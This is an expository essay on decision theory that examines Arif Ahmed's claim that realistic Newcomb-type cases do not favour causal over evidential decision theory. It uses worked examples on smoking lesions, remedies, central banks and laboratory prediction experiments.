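# Ahmed's argument that realistic Newcomb problems do not favour causal over evidential decision theory

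## What the two theories say and what a realistic test case must show

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what will result. The usual answer is that she should take the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Philosophers disagree about which probabilities to use. In causal decision theory (CDT), they reflect what her acts would cause, while in evidential decision theory (EDT), they reflect what her acts are evidence for, whether or not the acts cause it.

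The two theories nearly always agree, because an act that produces a good result is usually also a sign of one. They can disagree when an act is a sign of something it cannot affect. Critics of EDT argue that its advice in such cases is plainly bad. For example, if smoking were only a symptom of a condition that causes cancer, EDT would apparently recommend giving up a harmless pleasure. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), the Cambridge philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that most of the supposed real-life counterexamples fail because EDT and CDT recommend the same act in them, and that where the theories do disagree, EDT's advice is at least as good. Ahmed is an evidentialist, meaning he denies that rational choice must take account of causal information, while his causalist opponents hold that it must.

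### The formulas

Let Pr stand for the agent's own probabilities and u for how much she values an outcome. Let the states S be a list of ways the world might be, exactly one of which obtains, and none of which her act can affect. The value of an act A is then, for EDT,

V(A) = Σ Pr(S | A) × u(S & A)

and for CDT,

U(A) = Σ Pr(S) × u(S & A).

The only difference is that EDT uses the probability of each state given the act, while CDT uses the state's unconditional probability. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, explains informally that under EDT you choose the act that gives the best news about the world, and under CDT the act that does most to improve it. Ahmed's slogan for EDT, in his later book *Evidential Decision Theory*, is "Do what you most want to learn that you will do."

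An example from Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows why the choice of states matters. A student would rather not have studied if she is going to pass her exam (value 5 against 1), and also if she is going to fail (−2 against −8). Not studying is therefore the dominant option, the one with the better outcome in every state, but it is obviously the wrong choice. She is 90 per cent confident of passing if she studies and 20 per cent if she doesn't, so under EDT, studying has an expected value of 0.1 and not studying −0.6.

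CDT reaches the same figures using different states. It cannot use passing and failing as states, because studying affects them. Suitable states would be "I pass only if I study", "I pass either way" and "I fail either way". With probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, the values again come to 0.1 and −0.6. Both theories therefore reject the student's reasoning, but for different reasons. Weirich (2015), reviewing Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, reports that Ahmed allows arguments from dominance only where the states are evidentially independent of the options, whereas causalists require causal independence.

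### Newcomb's problem

The difference matters in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. She can take only the opaque box or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. She knows all this, and nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque box.

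Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works the case with a predictor who is right nine times in ten, whichever way the agent chooses:

V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000 dollars

V(both boxes) = 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000 dollars

EDT therefore favours taking one box, and does so for any predictor with a success rate above 50.05 per cent. Under CDT the success rate makes no difference. If p is the agent's probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth 1,000,000p dollars and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000 dollars, so taking both is worth 1,000 dollars more whatever p is.

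In every Newcomb problem, one option is better whatever the state, and the agent cannot affect the state, but her choice is evidence about it. People who take one box point out that one-boxers nearly always leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that a friend who could see into the opaque box and wanted the agent to do well would advise taking both, whatever she saw. Schwarz's textbook traces this argument to Nozick.

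Neither side has persuaded the other in half a century, and a causalist cannot refute EDT by appealing to a verdict that evidentialists reject. Philosophers have therefore looked for everyday cases. *Newcomb's Problem*, Spencer's review of a later collection that Ahmed edited, calls the familiar version "fantastical" but allows that realistic ones might arise in monetary policy, elections and prisoner's dilemmas. Medical versions have been the most influential because, as *Egan and Agents* notes, they permit a more confident verdict than Nozick's example does, and philosophers usually count that verdict in favour of CDT.

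### Who has to prove what

Ahmed opens his preface with "Causality is a pointless superstition," but he defends only the word "pointless". He grants that there are causal relations and asks whether beliefs about them have any special role in decisions. EDT needs only the agent's probabilities and values, while CDT also needs information about what her acts can influence. If the two theories always recommended the same act, this extra information would make no difference to her choice, so the burden of proof is on the causalist to find a case where using it leads to a better one.

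Schwarz, in *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality*, disputes part of Ahmed's claim that EDT is simpler than CDT. Ahmed complains that CDT is also harder to apply, because it requires the agent to consider very fine-grained hypotheses about the chances of each outcome. Schwarz replies that EDT looks easier only because Ahmed began with a preference ranking that already orders propositions by their value as news. If we begin instead with a ranking by how good things would be if a proposition were true, CDT is easier to apply. "It's a tie," he concludes. He also doubts that CDT needs any heavyweight notion of causation, since it can be stated in terms of what would happen if the agent chose this or that. But he agrees that EDT is conceptually simpler and that this counts in its favour. That seems right, and it is enough for Ahmed's purpose, provided simplicity is used only to decide between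 theories that advise equally well and not to excuse bad advice.

### What counts as realistic

Schwarz argues in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* that an agent can face Newcomb's problem even if no predictor like the one it describes exists. Both formulas use the agent's own probabilities, so she faces the problem if she believes that someone has predicted her choice.

He describes a set-up that might produce the belief. An experimenter tells you that the pill you have just swallowed stops you forming memories for the next few minutes. In front of you are a transparent box with 10 dollars and an opaque one with either 1,000 dollars or nothing, and the money you take will go to your favourite charity. The experimenter says that you took the same pill and faced the same choice yesterday, and that the opaque box now holds 1,000 dollars if you took only that box then, and nothing if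 you took both. You have watched him make this offer to other people, sometimes to the same person on successive days, and he correctly predicted their choices.

The other people could be paid actors, and the drug need not exist. Schwarz thinks that many people in this position would still be more than 80 per cent confident that the experimenter was telling the truth. EDT favours taking the single box at much lower levels of confidence. Since 10 dollars is one per cent of 1,000, it favours that choice if making it raises the probability of finding the money there by more than one percentage point.

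Religion may supply a realistic case that needs no laboratory. Schwarz credits the philosopher Michael Resnik with observing that Calvinists who believe in predestination in effect face a Newcomb problem. They believe God decided long ago who is saved. Resisting temptation cannot change that decision, but it is a sign of having been chosen, and giving in is more enjoyable whether or not one was chosen. Gallow remarks that it does not matter whether the theology is true, because Calvinists believe it. Ahmed discusses a Calvinist problem in the introduction to his book, but not in the chapter on realistic cases.

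These examples make it hard to maintain that nobody could ever face a Newcomb problem. But they help the causalist less than one might hope. The pill case has the same structure as Nozick's, so anyone who takes one box in Nozick's case will also take one box in the pill case. Someone who thinks one-boxing is sensible can also think the Calvinist's self-restraint is sensible. The causalist needs a case in which the agent's act is still evidence about the state after she has considered everything she knows, and in which evidential decision theory gives clearly bad advice. Newcomb's problem meets the first condition, but it is generally agreed not to meet the second.

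Schwarz has a more fundamental objection, which is that the case need not be realistic. If we can coherently describe a situation in which EDT gives clearly bad advice, that is a problem for EDT, however rarely such situations occur. Some philosophers may dispute that a given description is coherent. Huw Price, for instance, has held that an agent who takes the contents of the box to depend evidentially on her choice must also take them to depend on it causally, so the standard description of Newcomb's problem fails. But we can't dismiss a counterexample just because it would never happen, since a theory of rational choice is supposed to cover whatever an agent might reasonably believe.

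Ahmed's argument can still weaken the case for causal decision theory even though it covers only realistic cases. Causalists turned to everyday life because they expected to find agreement there, and they lose that support if their everyday examples fail. Success would also go a long way towards establishing the claim in the preface, because information that never improves an actual decision has little practical point. But an argument limited to realistic cases cannot establish EDT as the correct theory of rationality. Ahmed must also defend EDT's advice in unrealistic cases, and he does so in a later chapter, where he argues for taking one box in Newcomb's original problem.

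### Remedies and the troubles they treat

The simplest everyday objection to evidential decision theory is that it might seem to advise against all remedies. The theory relies on correlations, and people who take a remedy are more likely than others to have the condition it treats. In *Causation and Decision Theory*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2021) writes that if agents used ordinary conditional probabilities, patients would avoid the doctor to make serious illness less probable, and people would tamper with barometers to make storms less probable.

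Ahmed deals with Pearl first in his chapter, under the heading "Remedial cases", and brings in the notion of screening off. One fact screens off an act from a state when, once the fact is known, the act gives no further evidence about the state. An invented example shows how this can answer Pearl. Suppose that a town has 1,000 inhabitants, some of whom have a serious illness:

| | Go to the doctor | Stay at home |
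|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 150 people, 60 of them ill | 50 people, 20 of them ill |
| No chest pain | 100 people, 1 of them ill | 700 people, 7 of them ill |

Of the 250 people who go to the doctor, 61 (24.4 per cent) are ill. Of the 750 who stay at home, 27 (3.6 per cent) are ill. Suppose the illness means a loss of 100 units of value without treatment and 20 with it, and the visit itself means a loss of 1. Pearl's foolish patient, who applies the town's figures to himself, would expect to lose 5.88 by going and 3.6 by staying, so he would stay at home.

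But EDT uses the agent's own probabilities at the time of choice, and she knows whether her chest hurts. If it does, her probability of being ill is 40 per cent whether she goes (60 in 150) or stays (20 in 50), so the pain screens off the visit from the illness. Her expected loss is now 9 if she goes and 40 if she stays, so EDT recommends going. If her chest doesn't hurt, the probability is one per cent either way, and EDT recommends staying home. CDT gives the same advice in both situations, because the two formulas are identical when Pr(S | A) equals Pr(S).

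The same reasoning applies to a barometer. Its reading is evidence about the weather when air pressure has moved the needle. But someone who turns the needle by hand knows she has done so, and the new reading gives her no evidence about storms.

Another of Pearl's examples is less straightforward, because the agent doesn't know the fact that would screen off the misleading correlation. Suppose a drug helps both men and women, but those who take it recover less often overall, because women take it more often and recover less often with or without it. A doctor who simply followed the overall and sex-specific recovery rates would prescribe the drug to any patient whose sex she knew and withhold it from any patient whose sex she didn't. An evidentialist can answer that the doctor's prescription is no evidence about the patient's sex, because she doesn't know the patient's sex and so it can't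 be guiding her decision. Drug use and sex are correlated among the patients in the records, but she has no reason to extend that correlation to her own choice.

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, suspects that this is causal reasoning under another name. He accepts that a sophisticated version of EDT can handle examples of this kind, but says that, from a causalist's standpoint, it does so by holding fixed the confounders, the factors that create a misleading correlation between act and state. The woman with chest pain can answer that she didn't pick out the pain as a confounder, but took account of everything she knew, including the pain. The barometer case is harder to answer, because she presumably knows that a needle turned by hand is no guide to the weather because she knows what moves needles. An evidentialist can concede that causal beliefs helped to form her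 probabilities and still insist that the rule for choosing need not mention causes. Vassend replies that the difference between the theories disappears if there are no limits on how each side may justify its probabilities.

Vassend also offers an ordinary case with no Newcomb structure. A computer usually works well but sometimes freezes, there is no repair shop nearby, and its owner knows nothing about computers. She should leave it alone, and the natural reason is that doing so changes nothing, while any tinkering will probably make it worse. Vassend argues that EDT cannot represent this reasoning. If the owner assigns probabilities to her own acts, the overall probability that the computer works is an average of its probabilities given each act, so if tinkering lowers that probability, leaving the computer alone must raise it. The observation is good, but it concerns how EDT explains the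 choice. EDT still recommends leaving the computer alone, so the case does not supply the better advice that Ahmed demands from the causalist.

To find a realistic case where the two theories disagree, causalists need a link between the act and the harm that the agent cannot feel, see or rule out. The standard candidate is a gene that inclines its carriers to smoke and separately gives them cancer. Evidentialists reply with the tickle defence. They argue that once the agent knows her own desires and beliefs, choosing to smoke gives her no further evidence that she has the gene, just as in the case of the chest pain.

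## Smoking, Solomon and the tickle defence

The smoking example began as a serious scientific hypothesis. In *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy*, a collection of letters and lectures, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher (1959) denied that the association between cigarettes and lung cancer proved that smoking caused the disease. He suggested that the early stages of the disease might make people want to smoke, or that a person's genes might influence both the habit and the disease.

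Fisher supported the genetic hypothesis with data on twins. In a German sample of men, 24 per cent of identical pairs had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 51 per cent of non-identical pairs. A critic objected that identical twins might simply copy each other, so Fisher turned to a second sample that included identical twins separated at or soon after birth. Of these 27 pairs, 4 had different habits, about the same proportion as among identical pairs who grew up together (5 of 26). This is reasonable evidence that genes influence who smokes, but it doesn't show that the same genes cause cancer. Fisher's hypothesis is in fact false, because smoking does cause lung cancer. It can still serve as an example in decision theory because, as with the Calvinists' theology, an agent could believe it.

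Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a case with the same structure in their 1978 paper "Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility". King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife, which he knows would be unjust. He believes that a king's charisma depends on his genes and early childhood, and that he can't change it now. Charismatic kings tend to act justly and rarely lose their thrones, while uncharismatic kings tend to act unjustly and often face successful revolts. Their ignoble bearing causes these revolts, not their injustice. Solomon doesn't know whether he is charismatic. Sending for the woman would be evidence that a revolt was coming, but it would not cause one.

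According to *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which credits the smoking version to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, Gibbard and Harper wanted to show that taking one box in Newcomb's problem is irrational. Giving up smoking would clearly be irrational if smoking were only a symptom of the condition that causes cancer. Taking one box is irrational by analogy, since the agent can no more put money in the box than remove the condition. The analogy fails if EDT also recommends smoking, because an evidentialist could then smoke and take one box without giving up her theory.

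In Ahmed's version, Smoking Lesion, Susan believes that smoking and lung cancer go together only because a lesion tends to cause both. She prefers smoking to not smoking, whether or not she is going to get cancer. Ahmed agrees with the causalists that she should smoke. Some evidentialists would rather defend abstaining, as the online essay *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* does for a medical version of Solomon's problem, but they don't need to if Ahmed is right that EDT also recommends smoking.

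### A worked example

Suppose that half the population has the lesion. Of the people who have it, 80 per cent smoke and 90 per cent get cancer. Of the people who don't, 20 per cent smoke and 10 per cent get cancer. Smoking makes no difference to the risk of cancer within either group. Susan assigns smoking a utility of 1 and cancer a utility of −100.

Four in five smokers then have the lesion, compared with one in five non-smokers. If Susan knows nothing else about herself that bears on the matter, EDT gives

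V(smoke) = 1 − 100 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = −73

V(abstain) = −100 × (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = −26

and CDT, which keeps the probability of the lesion at one half, gives

U(smoke) = 1 − 100 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = −49

U(abstain) = −100 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = −50

EDT therefore recommends abstaining by a wide margin, and CDT recommends smoking by exactly the value of the pleasure.

Now suppose that the lesion makes people smoke by giving them an urge to smoke, and that Susan feels the urge. From this she can already infer that she has the lesion with a probability of, say, 80 per cent. Suppose also that among people with the same urge, smokers are no more likely to have the lesion than non-smokers. The urge then screens off the act from the lesion, so her probability of cancer is 74 per cent whether or not she smokes. Smoking has a value of −73 and abstaining −74. If she feels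 no urge, and this puts the probability of the lesion at 20 per cent, the values are −25 and −26. EDT recommends smoking in both situations, as CDT does.

This is the tickle defence, so called because the agent is supposed to feel the hidden cause's influence as a sort of tickle. Once Susan feels the urge, she already has the bad news about the hidden cause, and resisting the urge can't make that news any better.

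### The two premises

Ahmed turns the defence into a general argument. Its mental causation premise is that the undesirable condition produces the act only through the agent's present desires and beliefs. Its transparency premise is that she knows enough about those desires and beliefs that her choice gives her no further evidence about them. He concludes that the agent takes neither option to be evidence of the undesirable condition. Since one option is better whether or not the condition is present, EDT recommends that option, just as CDT does.

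The inference also assumes that if the lesion affects Susan's choice only through her desires and beliefs, then someone who knows those desires and beliefs should not treat the choice as further evidence of the lesion. This link between causes and evidence is an instance of what statisticians call the causal Markov condition. As in the barometer case, an evidentialist can accept the condition as a guide to forming probabilities.

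*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) treats the smoking lesion as a relatively uncontroversial test case, but its definition of an act helps to show what Ahmed's mental causation premise rules out. Sjölander defines an agent's act as the output of her decision theory applied to her subjective model of the world, which includes how probable she thinks outcomes are and how much she values them. If an agent fits this definition exactly, a lesion could make her more likely to smoke only by changing her beliefs, her desires or her decision rule. In real people, it might also do so by making them fail to do what they have decided to do. Ahmed needs the lesion to work through beliefs or desires, so his premise rules out the other two routes.

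That is the natural way to understand the original hypothesis. Fisher suggested that people take up cigarettes, cigars or pipes partly because of "their personal temperaments and dispositions". Ahmed adds that in many known cases a person's earlier states affect her present desires, and that smoking is thought to increase the desire to smoke by activating the brain's reward pathway.

An evidentialist could extend the argument to Solomon. If a lack of charisma makes kings unjust by making them care less about justice or more about their own pleasure, Solomon can ask himself how much he cares about each. The answer may worry him, but once he knows it, sending for the woman will not make a revolt more probable. The defence is less convincing here than in Susan's case, because a craving for a cigarette is easier to notice than a weak concern for justice.

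### Genes that do not work through desire

Bas van Fraassen proposed a case in which the mental causation premise is false. The gene in his case affects whether people carry out their intentions, so carriers who intend not to smoke often smoke anyway. An agent could know all her desires and still not know whether she had this gene. Ahmed replies that her real choice is then between not smoking and trying to smoke. Smoking may be evidence of the gene, but trying to smoke is not, so EDT recommends trying.

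We can check this reply by changing the worked example. Suppose the gene has no effect on what people decide, but 60 per cent of carriers who decide to abstain smoke anyway. Everyone else does as they decided. Smoking after deciding to abstain is then conclusive evidence of the gene, but the decision itself is no evidence either way, so the probability of cancer stays at 50 per cent. Deciding to smoke has a value of −49, and deciding to abstain has a value of −49.7, because she still has a 30 per cent chance of getting the pleasure of smoking. EDT and CDT agree on these figures and recommend deciding to smoke.

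There are reasons to redescribe the options as Ahmed does that are independent of his defence of evidential decision theory. Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, argues that an agent's options are typically the decisions she is certain she can make, because an option must be available to her both in fact and from her own point of view. Someone whose arm has secretly been strapped down can decide to raise it but can't raise it. Mullen distinguishes the decision from the trying, which includes the nerve signals and muscle contractions that follow. Ahmed would be safer counting the decision as the option, since a gene could also interfere with the trying.

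In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (August 2026), a causalist reply, the statistician Radford Neal considers a lesion that instead affects the agent's decision rule. People with and without the lesion have the same desires and the same beliefs about the case, so there is no distinctive urge for the agent to notice. Those who have it tend to follow CDT and smoke, while those who don't tend to follow EDT and abstain. Neal thinks most people will still judge that the agent should smoke, though EDT apparently advises against it.

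Neal then supposes that the agent could pay a small sum to find out whether she has the lesion. CDT advises her not to pay, because it recommends smoking whatever the result. He says EDT would have her pay and then smoke regardless, which seems to him "clearly irrational". With the numbers used above, whether EDT gives this advice depends on her probability of having the lesion when she is offered the test. If she is already sure that she would abstain without a test, that probability is 20 per cent. Testing and then smoking has a value of −25 before the fee, against −26 for abstaining, so EDT would pay any fee below 1. If the probability is still 50 per cent, testing and then smoking has a value of −49, and EDT would turn down even a free test in order to abstain. Neither policy looks sensible to a causalist. Both calculations assume that taking the test is not itself a sign of the lesion.

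Ahmed replies to a similar objection about Newcomb's problem that the agent faces different problems before and after she gets the information. Her act is a symptom beforehand but not afterwards, so different choices can be rational at the two times. This reply is consistent, but it will only satisfy someone who already thinks that symptoms matter.

A better reply is that the case may not be coherent. If the agent knows which rule she follows, she already has whatever evidence that rule gives about the lesion, and her act gives her no more. EDT would then advise her to smoke. But the case assumes a correlation between following EDT and abstaining, which disappears if people who follow EDT smoke. The causalist therefore has to add that the agent can't tell which rule she follows. According to Neal, Ahmed regards this kind of case as impossible. That is probably too strong, since brain injuries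 and strokes do alter how people think, as Neal points out. But it is hard to name an actual medical condition that changes a person's view of decision theory without changing her desires.

### Not knowing one's own desires

The transparency premise is more vulnerable. David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, accepted in his 1981 paper "Causal Decision Theory" that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise partly rational people, who may be unable to tell how strong their beliefs and desires are before they act. *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* similarly argues that all of us are imperfectly reliable at identifying our own probabilities and values.

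Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, goes further than Lewis and sees no good reason to think that even a rational agent must have full information about her desires. Ahmed, citing Paul Horwich, suggests that without this information she couldn't apply a decision rule at all. Schwarz replies that decision theory requires her to choose an act that is best given her actual beliefs and desires, not to apply a rule in that sense, and that she could choose such acts reliably while being completely ignorant of those beliefs and desires. He adds that Ahmed himself, earlier in the book, treats beliefs and desires as a way of summarising an agent's preferences, and that nothing in the axioms Ahmed uses for this implies that the agent knows her beliefs and desires.

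Schwarz seems to be right about this. A person can consistently choose the foods she likes best without being able to rank them when asked. Ahmed can still say that Susan will usually know about her craving for a cigarette, but knowing roughly how strong the craving is may not be enough.

In the worked example, any change in the probability of the lesion changes the probability of cancer by 0.8 times as much. Smoking has a value of 1 and cancer −100, so EDT recommends abstaining if the lesion is more than 1.25 percentage points more probable given smoking than given abstaining. Suppose Susan feels an urge but is slightly unsure how strong it is. If she smokes, she will conclude that it was a little stronger than she thought, and put the probability of the lesion at 81 per cent. If she abstains, she will put it at 79 per cent. Under EDT, smoking then has a value of −73.8 and abstaining −73.2,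 while CDT still favours smoking by 1. If cancer were 10,000 times as bad as smoking is good, which is closer to how most people would see it, a difference of just over one hundredth of a percentage point would be enough for EDT to recommend abstaining.

The tickle defence therefore requires a lot of self-knowledge when the pleasure is small and the harm is great, as in the medical cases. Susan's urge must account for almost all of the correlation between smoking and the lesion, not just most of it. A causalist can reasonably object that few real people know themselves this well, but an evidentialist can answer that few have any evidence for such a small remaining correlation either. General statistics on smokers wouldn't provide it, because Susan needs to know how often the lesion occurs in people with her particular urge who smoke, compared with those who have the urge but don't smoke.

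### An argument by contradiction

Ahmed has a second argument that does not require Susan to know so much about her desires. In Schwarz's reconstruction, we first suppose that she should not smoke according to EDT. Smoking must then be worse news for her than abstaining. Suppose she knows this, and also knows that if she abstains, this will be her reason. If she abstains, she learns only that she avoided smoking because it was bad news. She may infer that she is inclined to follow EDT, but she learns nothing about the lesion. Smoking is therefore irrelevant to whether she has the lesion, so it isn't bad news, which contradicts the assumption.

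The step from abstaining to smoking is valid if she gives both acts some probability. As in Vassend's computer example, the overall probability is an average of the probabilities given each act, so if abstaining leaves it unchanged, smoking must too.

The same reasoning helps with some cases in which the influence on the agent is completely hidden. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, describes someone at the cinema who wants popcorn but is nearly sure it has sold out. She is also nearly sure that the cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen whenever there is some left, too briefly for anyone to notice, and that she will go to the lobby only if this signal influences her. Going would then be an almost certain sign that there is popcorn, so EDT seems to recommend going, even though she is nearly sure she would find none. But if she went because she had worked out that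 going was good news, that reasoning would explain her choice, and going would be no sign of the signal. To keep the evidential link, Sobel has to assume that she would hardly ever go for that reason. He could defend this assumption by saying that the signal might influence her reasoning without her knowledge.

Schwarz is not sure he follows Ahmed's argument, but he offers a case that would escape it, which he calls Smoking Lesion 2. The gene now causes a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Other people have at most a weak desire to smoke. The agent is not a carrier, but she doesn't know this. She slightly prefers smoking to not smoking, and strongly prefers not getting cancer.

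Suppose that smoking is worth 200 to carriers and 1 to everyone else, with the other figures unchanged. Suppose also that everyone follows EDT, that all carriers smoke and that nobody else does. Smoking is then conclusive evidence of the gene. For a carrier, smoking has a value of 200 − 90 = 110 and abstaining −10, so she smokes. For a non-carrier, smoking has a value of 1 − 90 = −89 and abstaining −10, so she abstains. Their choices produce the assumed correlation. Under CDT, the non-carrier should smoke, because smoking has a value of −49 and abstaining −50.

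This answers the complaint that the smoking lesion is incoherent because people who follow EDT would all make the same choice. It also avoids Ahmed's contradiction. His argument assumes the agent knows that smoking is worse news than abstaining, but smoking is better news if she carries the gene, and she doesn't know whether she does. If she abstains, she learns that her desire to smoke was weak enough for EDT to recommend abstaining, which is evidence that she doesn't have the gene.

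An argument like the one-boxers', based on who ends up better off, favours CDT here. Non-carriers lose 10 on average if they abstain but only 9 if they follow CDT and smoke, and carriers smoke under either theory.

*Smoking Lesion Steelman*, an online essay, develops a similar example with robots that choose according to their values but cannot find out what those values are. Half of them enjoy smoking and value it at 10, while the rest give it a slightly negative value. A hunter destroys every robot that enjoys smoking, whether or not it smokes, and the robot values being destroyed at −100. If only the robots that enjoy smoking smoked, smoking would be a sign of destruction, and EDT would recommend that they stop. If no robot smoked except by accident, smoking would not be a sign of destruction, and EDT would recommend that they start. They settle at smoking one and a half times as often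 as the others, which smoke only by accident, so they give up nearly all of a harmless pleasure. The essay concedes that this is a bad way to design an agent, but suggests that it is a fair model of one aspect of human ignorance.

A commenter on the essay attributes the problem to how the example calculates expected values. The robot treats its act as evidence about its values, but it judges every outcome by its actual values, even outcomes in which it would have different ones. The same objection applies to Smoking Lesion 2. If the agent judged each outcome by the desires she would have in it, smoking would have a value of 110 under EDT and abstaining −10, and both theories would favour smoking. But it is not obvious that she should do this. Someone who is glad not to be an addict need not count the satisfaction of an addict's cravings as a benefit, and decision theory normally uses the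 agent's current desires.

Schwarz is not fully convinced that his case is coherent, though it looks acceptable to him. He expects Ahmed to call it unrealistic, and disagrees because many popular psychological theories hold that unknown desires drive our actions. But the case requires more than an unknown desire. The agent must be unable to tell a mild liking for cigarettes from a craving that would outweigh cancer, and real addicts can usually tell. In the earlier example, Susan was unsure only of the exact strength of her urge. This small uncertainty is much more common, so it is a greater threat to Ahmed's claim about realistic cases. Ahmed suggests that Susan would resolve it while making up her mind.

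## Central banks, laboratory predictions and what deliberation reveals

A prediction can connect an act with an earlier state, as a gene can. In monetary policy, for example, the public tries to predict what the central bank will do. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a policymaker who can raise employment by expanding the money supply, but only if the expansion surprises people. If firms and workers expect it, they raise prices and wages in advance, and the bank gets inflation without extra jobs. Under the hypothesis of rational expectations, people make the best use of the information they have, so the bank can't count on surprising them. Roman Frydman, Gerald O'Driscoll and Andrew Schotter compared this choice to Newcomb's problem in 1982, and the philosopher John Broome took up the comparison in 1989.

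The following table gives the case some illustrative values:

| | Public expects expansion | Public expects contraction |
|---|---|---|
| Expand | Inflation, no extra jobs (−3) | Extra jobs (1) |
| Contract | Recession (−4) | Stable prices, no extra jobs (0) |

Expanding is better by 1 whatever the public expects, so CDT recommends it. But suppose the public has correctly forecast nine in ten of the bank's expansions and nine in ten of its contractions. If the bank adopts these figures as its own probabilities, expanding has a value of 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6 under EDT, and contracting 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4, so EDT recommends contracting. Both calculations assume that the bank chooses only once. A real bank must also consider how expanding now will affect expectations next year, and CDT can then recommend contracting too.

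Ahmed calls his version of the case "Expand or Contract?" and answers it with the tickle defence. The defence is easiest to apply if the public forecasts the decision from information that the bank also has. Suppose everyone looks at the unemployment figures, which are high half the time. When they are high, the public expects expansion and the bank expands nine times in ten. When they are low, the public expects contraction and the bank contracts nine times in ten. This produces the record described above. But the bank sees the figures before it decides. If unemployment is high, the public already expects expansion, so expanding is worth −3 and contracting −4. If unemployment is low, expanding is worth 1 and contracting 0. EDT therefore recommends expanding in both situations, as CDT does.

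If the bank always follows this advice and expands, the public will come to expect expansion, and the bank will get −3 every time when it could have had 0. Kydland and Prescott concluded that policymakers should follow fixed rules instead of choosing afresh each time. EDT and CDT can both recommend adopting a rule before the public forms its expectations, because the rule will then influence those expectations.

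The defence fails if the public knows something about the bank that the bank doesn't. Traders might have noticed that the governors usually give way when politicians criticise them, while the governors think they are immune to such pressure. By expanding, the governors would then learn something about themselves that the public had already used in its forecast. With the values in the table, however, EDT recommends contracting only if the probability that the public expected expansion is more than 25 percentage points higher given that the bank expands than given that it contracts. In Susan's case, a difference of just over one point in the probability of the lesion was enough. The bank can also use surveys and bond prices to find out what people expect. The two theories could still disagree about monetary policy, but only if the bank were surprisingly ignorant of both itself and the public.

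### A predictor in the laboratory

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, gave a version of Newcomb's problem to 40 people who had been playing games for points on a computer. One box held 20 points, and a second held either 250 points or nothing. They told the subjects that a program, which did not in fact exist, had analysed each subject's earlier choices and put the 250 points in the second box only if it predicted that the subject would take that box alone. They also said that 92 per cent of participants who took only the second box had found the points there, compared with 17 per cent of those who took both. According to *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, 65 per cent of the subjects took one box and 35 per cent took both.

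A subject who applied the stated figures to herself would expect 230 points from taking one box and 62.5 from taking both. But Shafir and Tversky attributed one-boxing to "quasi-magical thinking" rather than to EDT. They thought the one-boxers had failed to consider each possible content of the box in turn, and had acted as if they could influence the prediction without believing that they could.

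Some subjects may have believed that their choice could affect an earlier prediction. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes two newer studies. Most people took one box in the first, but most took both in the second, which did more to rule out such an effect. Anyone who believes in the effect should take one box under CDT as well, so we can't tell from the number of one-boxers how many people follow EDT.

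Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, thinks Shafir and Tversky's subjects arguably did face Newcomb's problem, because they only had to believe in the prediction. Ahmed disagrees and applies the tickle defence again, this time arguing that the subject's own inclination screens off her choice from the prediction. She can notice which way she leans when she first reads the problem. If her earlier choices reveal only what makes her lean that way, her final choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction.

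An invented example shows how this could be true of a very successful program. Suppose half the subjects lean towards one box and half towards both, and 95 per cent of each group choose as they first leaned. The program predicts one-boxing for 95 per cent of those who lean towards one box and 10 per cent of those who lean towards both, whatever they finally choose. About 91 per cent of one-boxers and 14 per cent of two-boxers then find the 250 points, which is close to what the experimenters said. But a subject who notices that she leans towards one box should expect 237.5 points from taking it and 257.5 from taking both. If she leans towards both, she should expect 25 points from taking one and 45 from taking both. EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes whichever way she leans.

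So an impressive record doesn't guarantee that the theories disagree. But a person's first inclination may not account for the whole record. Her earlier choices might also show how readily she changes her mind, in which case changing it would be further evidence about the prediction. With these stakes, EDT recommends taking one box if the 250 points are more than 8 percentage points more probable given that she takes one box than given that she takes both.

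Neal raises a further difficulty with a predictor that sorts people into groups by ordinary facts, such as age or education, and bases its predictions on how often the members of each group take one box. The agent knows which group she is in but not how its members tend to choose. If she takes one box, that is some evidence that people in her group usually do, and therefore that the predictor predicted she would. In a simple version, there are two groups of equal size, and she has no prior reason to think one-boxing is more common in either. If the predictor is right 70 per cent of the time overall, she should be 70 per cent confident that it is right about her, whichever option she takes.

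The participant knows every fact about herself that the predictor used, yet her choice is still evidence about the prediction, because she doesn't know what those facts indicate. If she learned how often the predictor expects people in her group to take one box, her choice would give her no further evidence about the prediction. Similarly, for a central bank's choice to give it no further evidence about what the public expects, the bank must have the same figures as the public and know roughly what the public infers from them.

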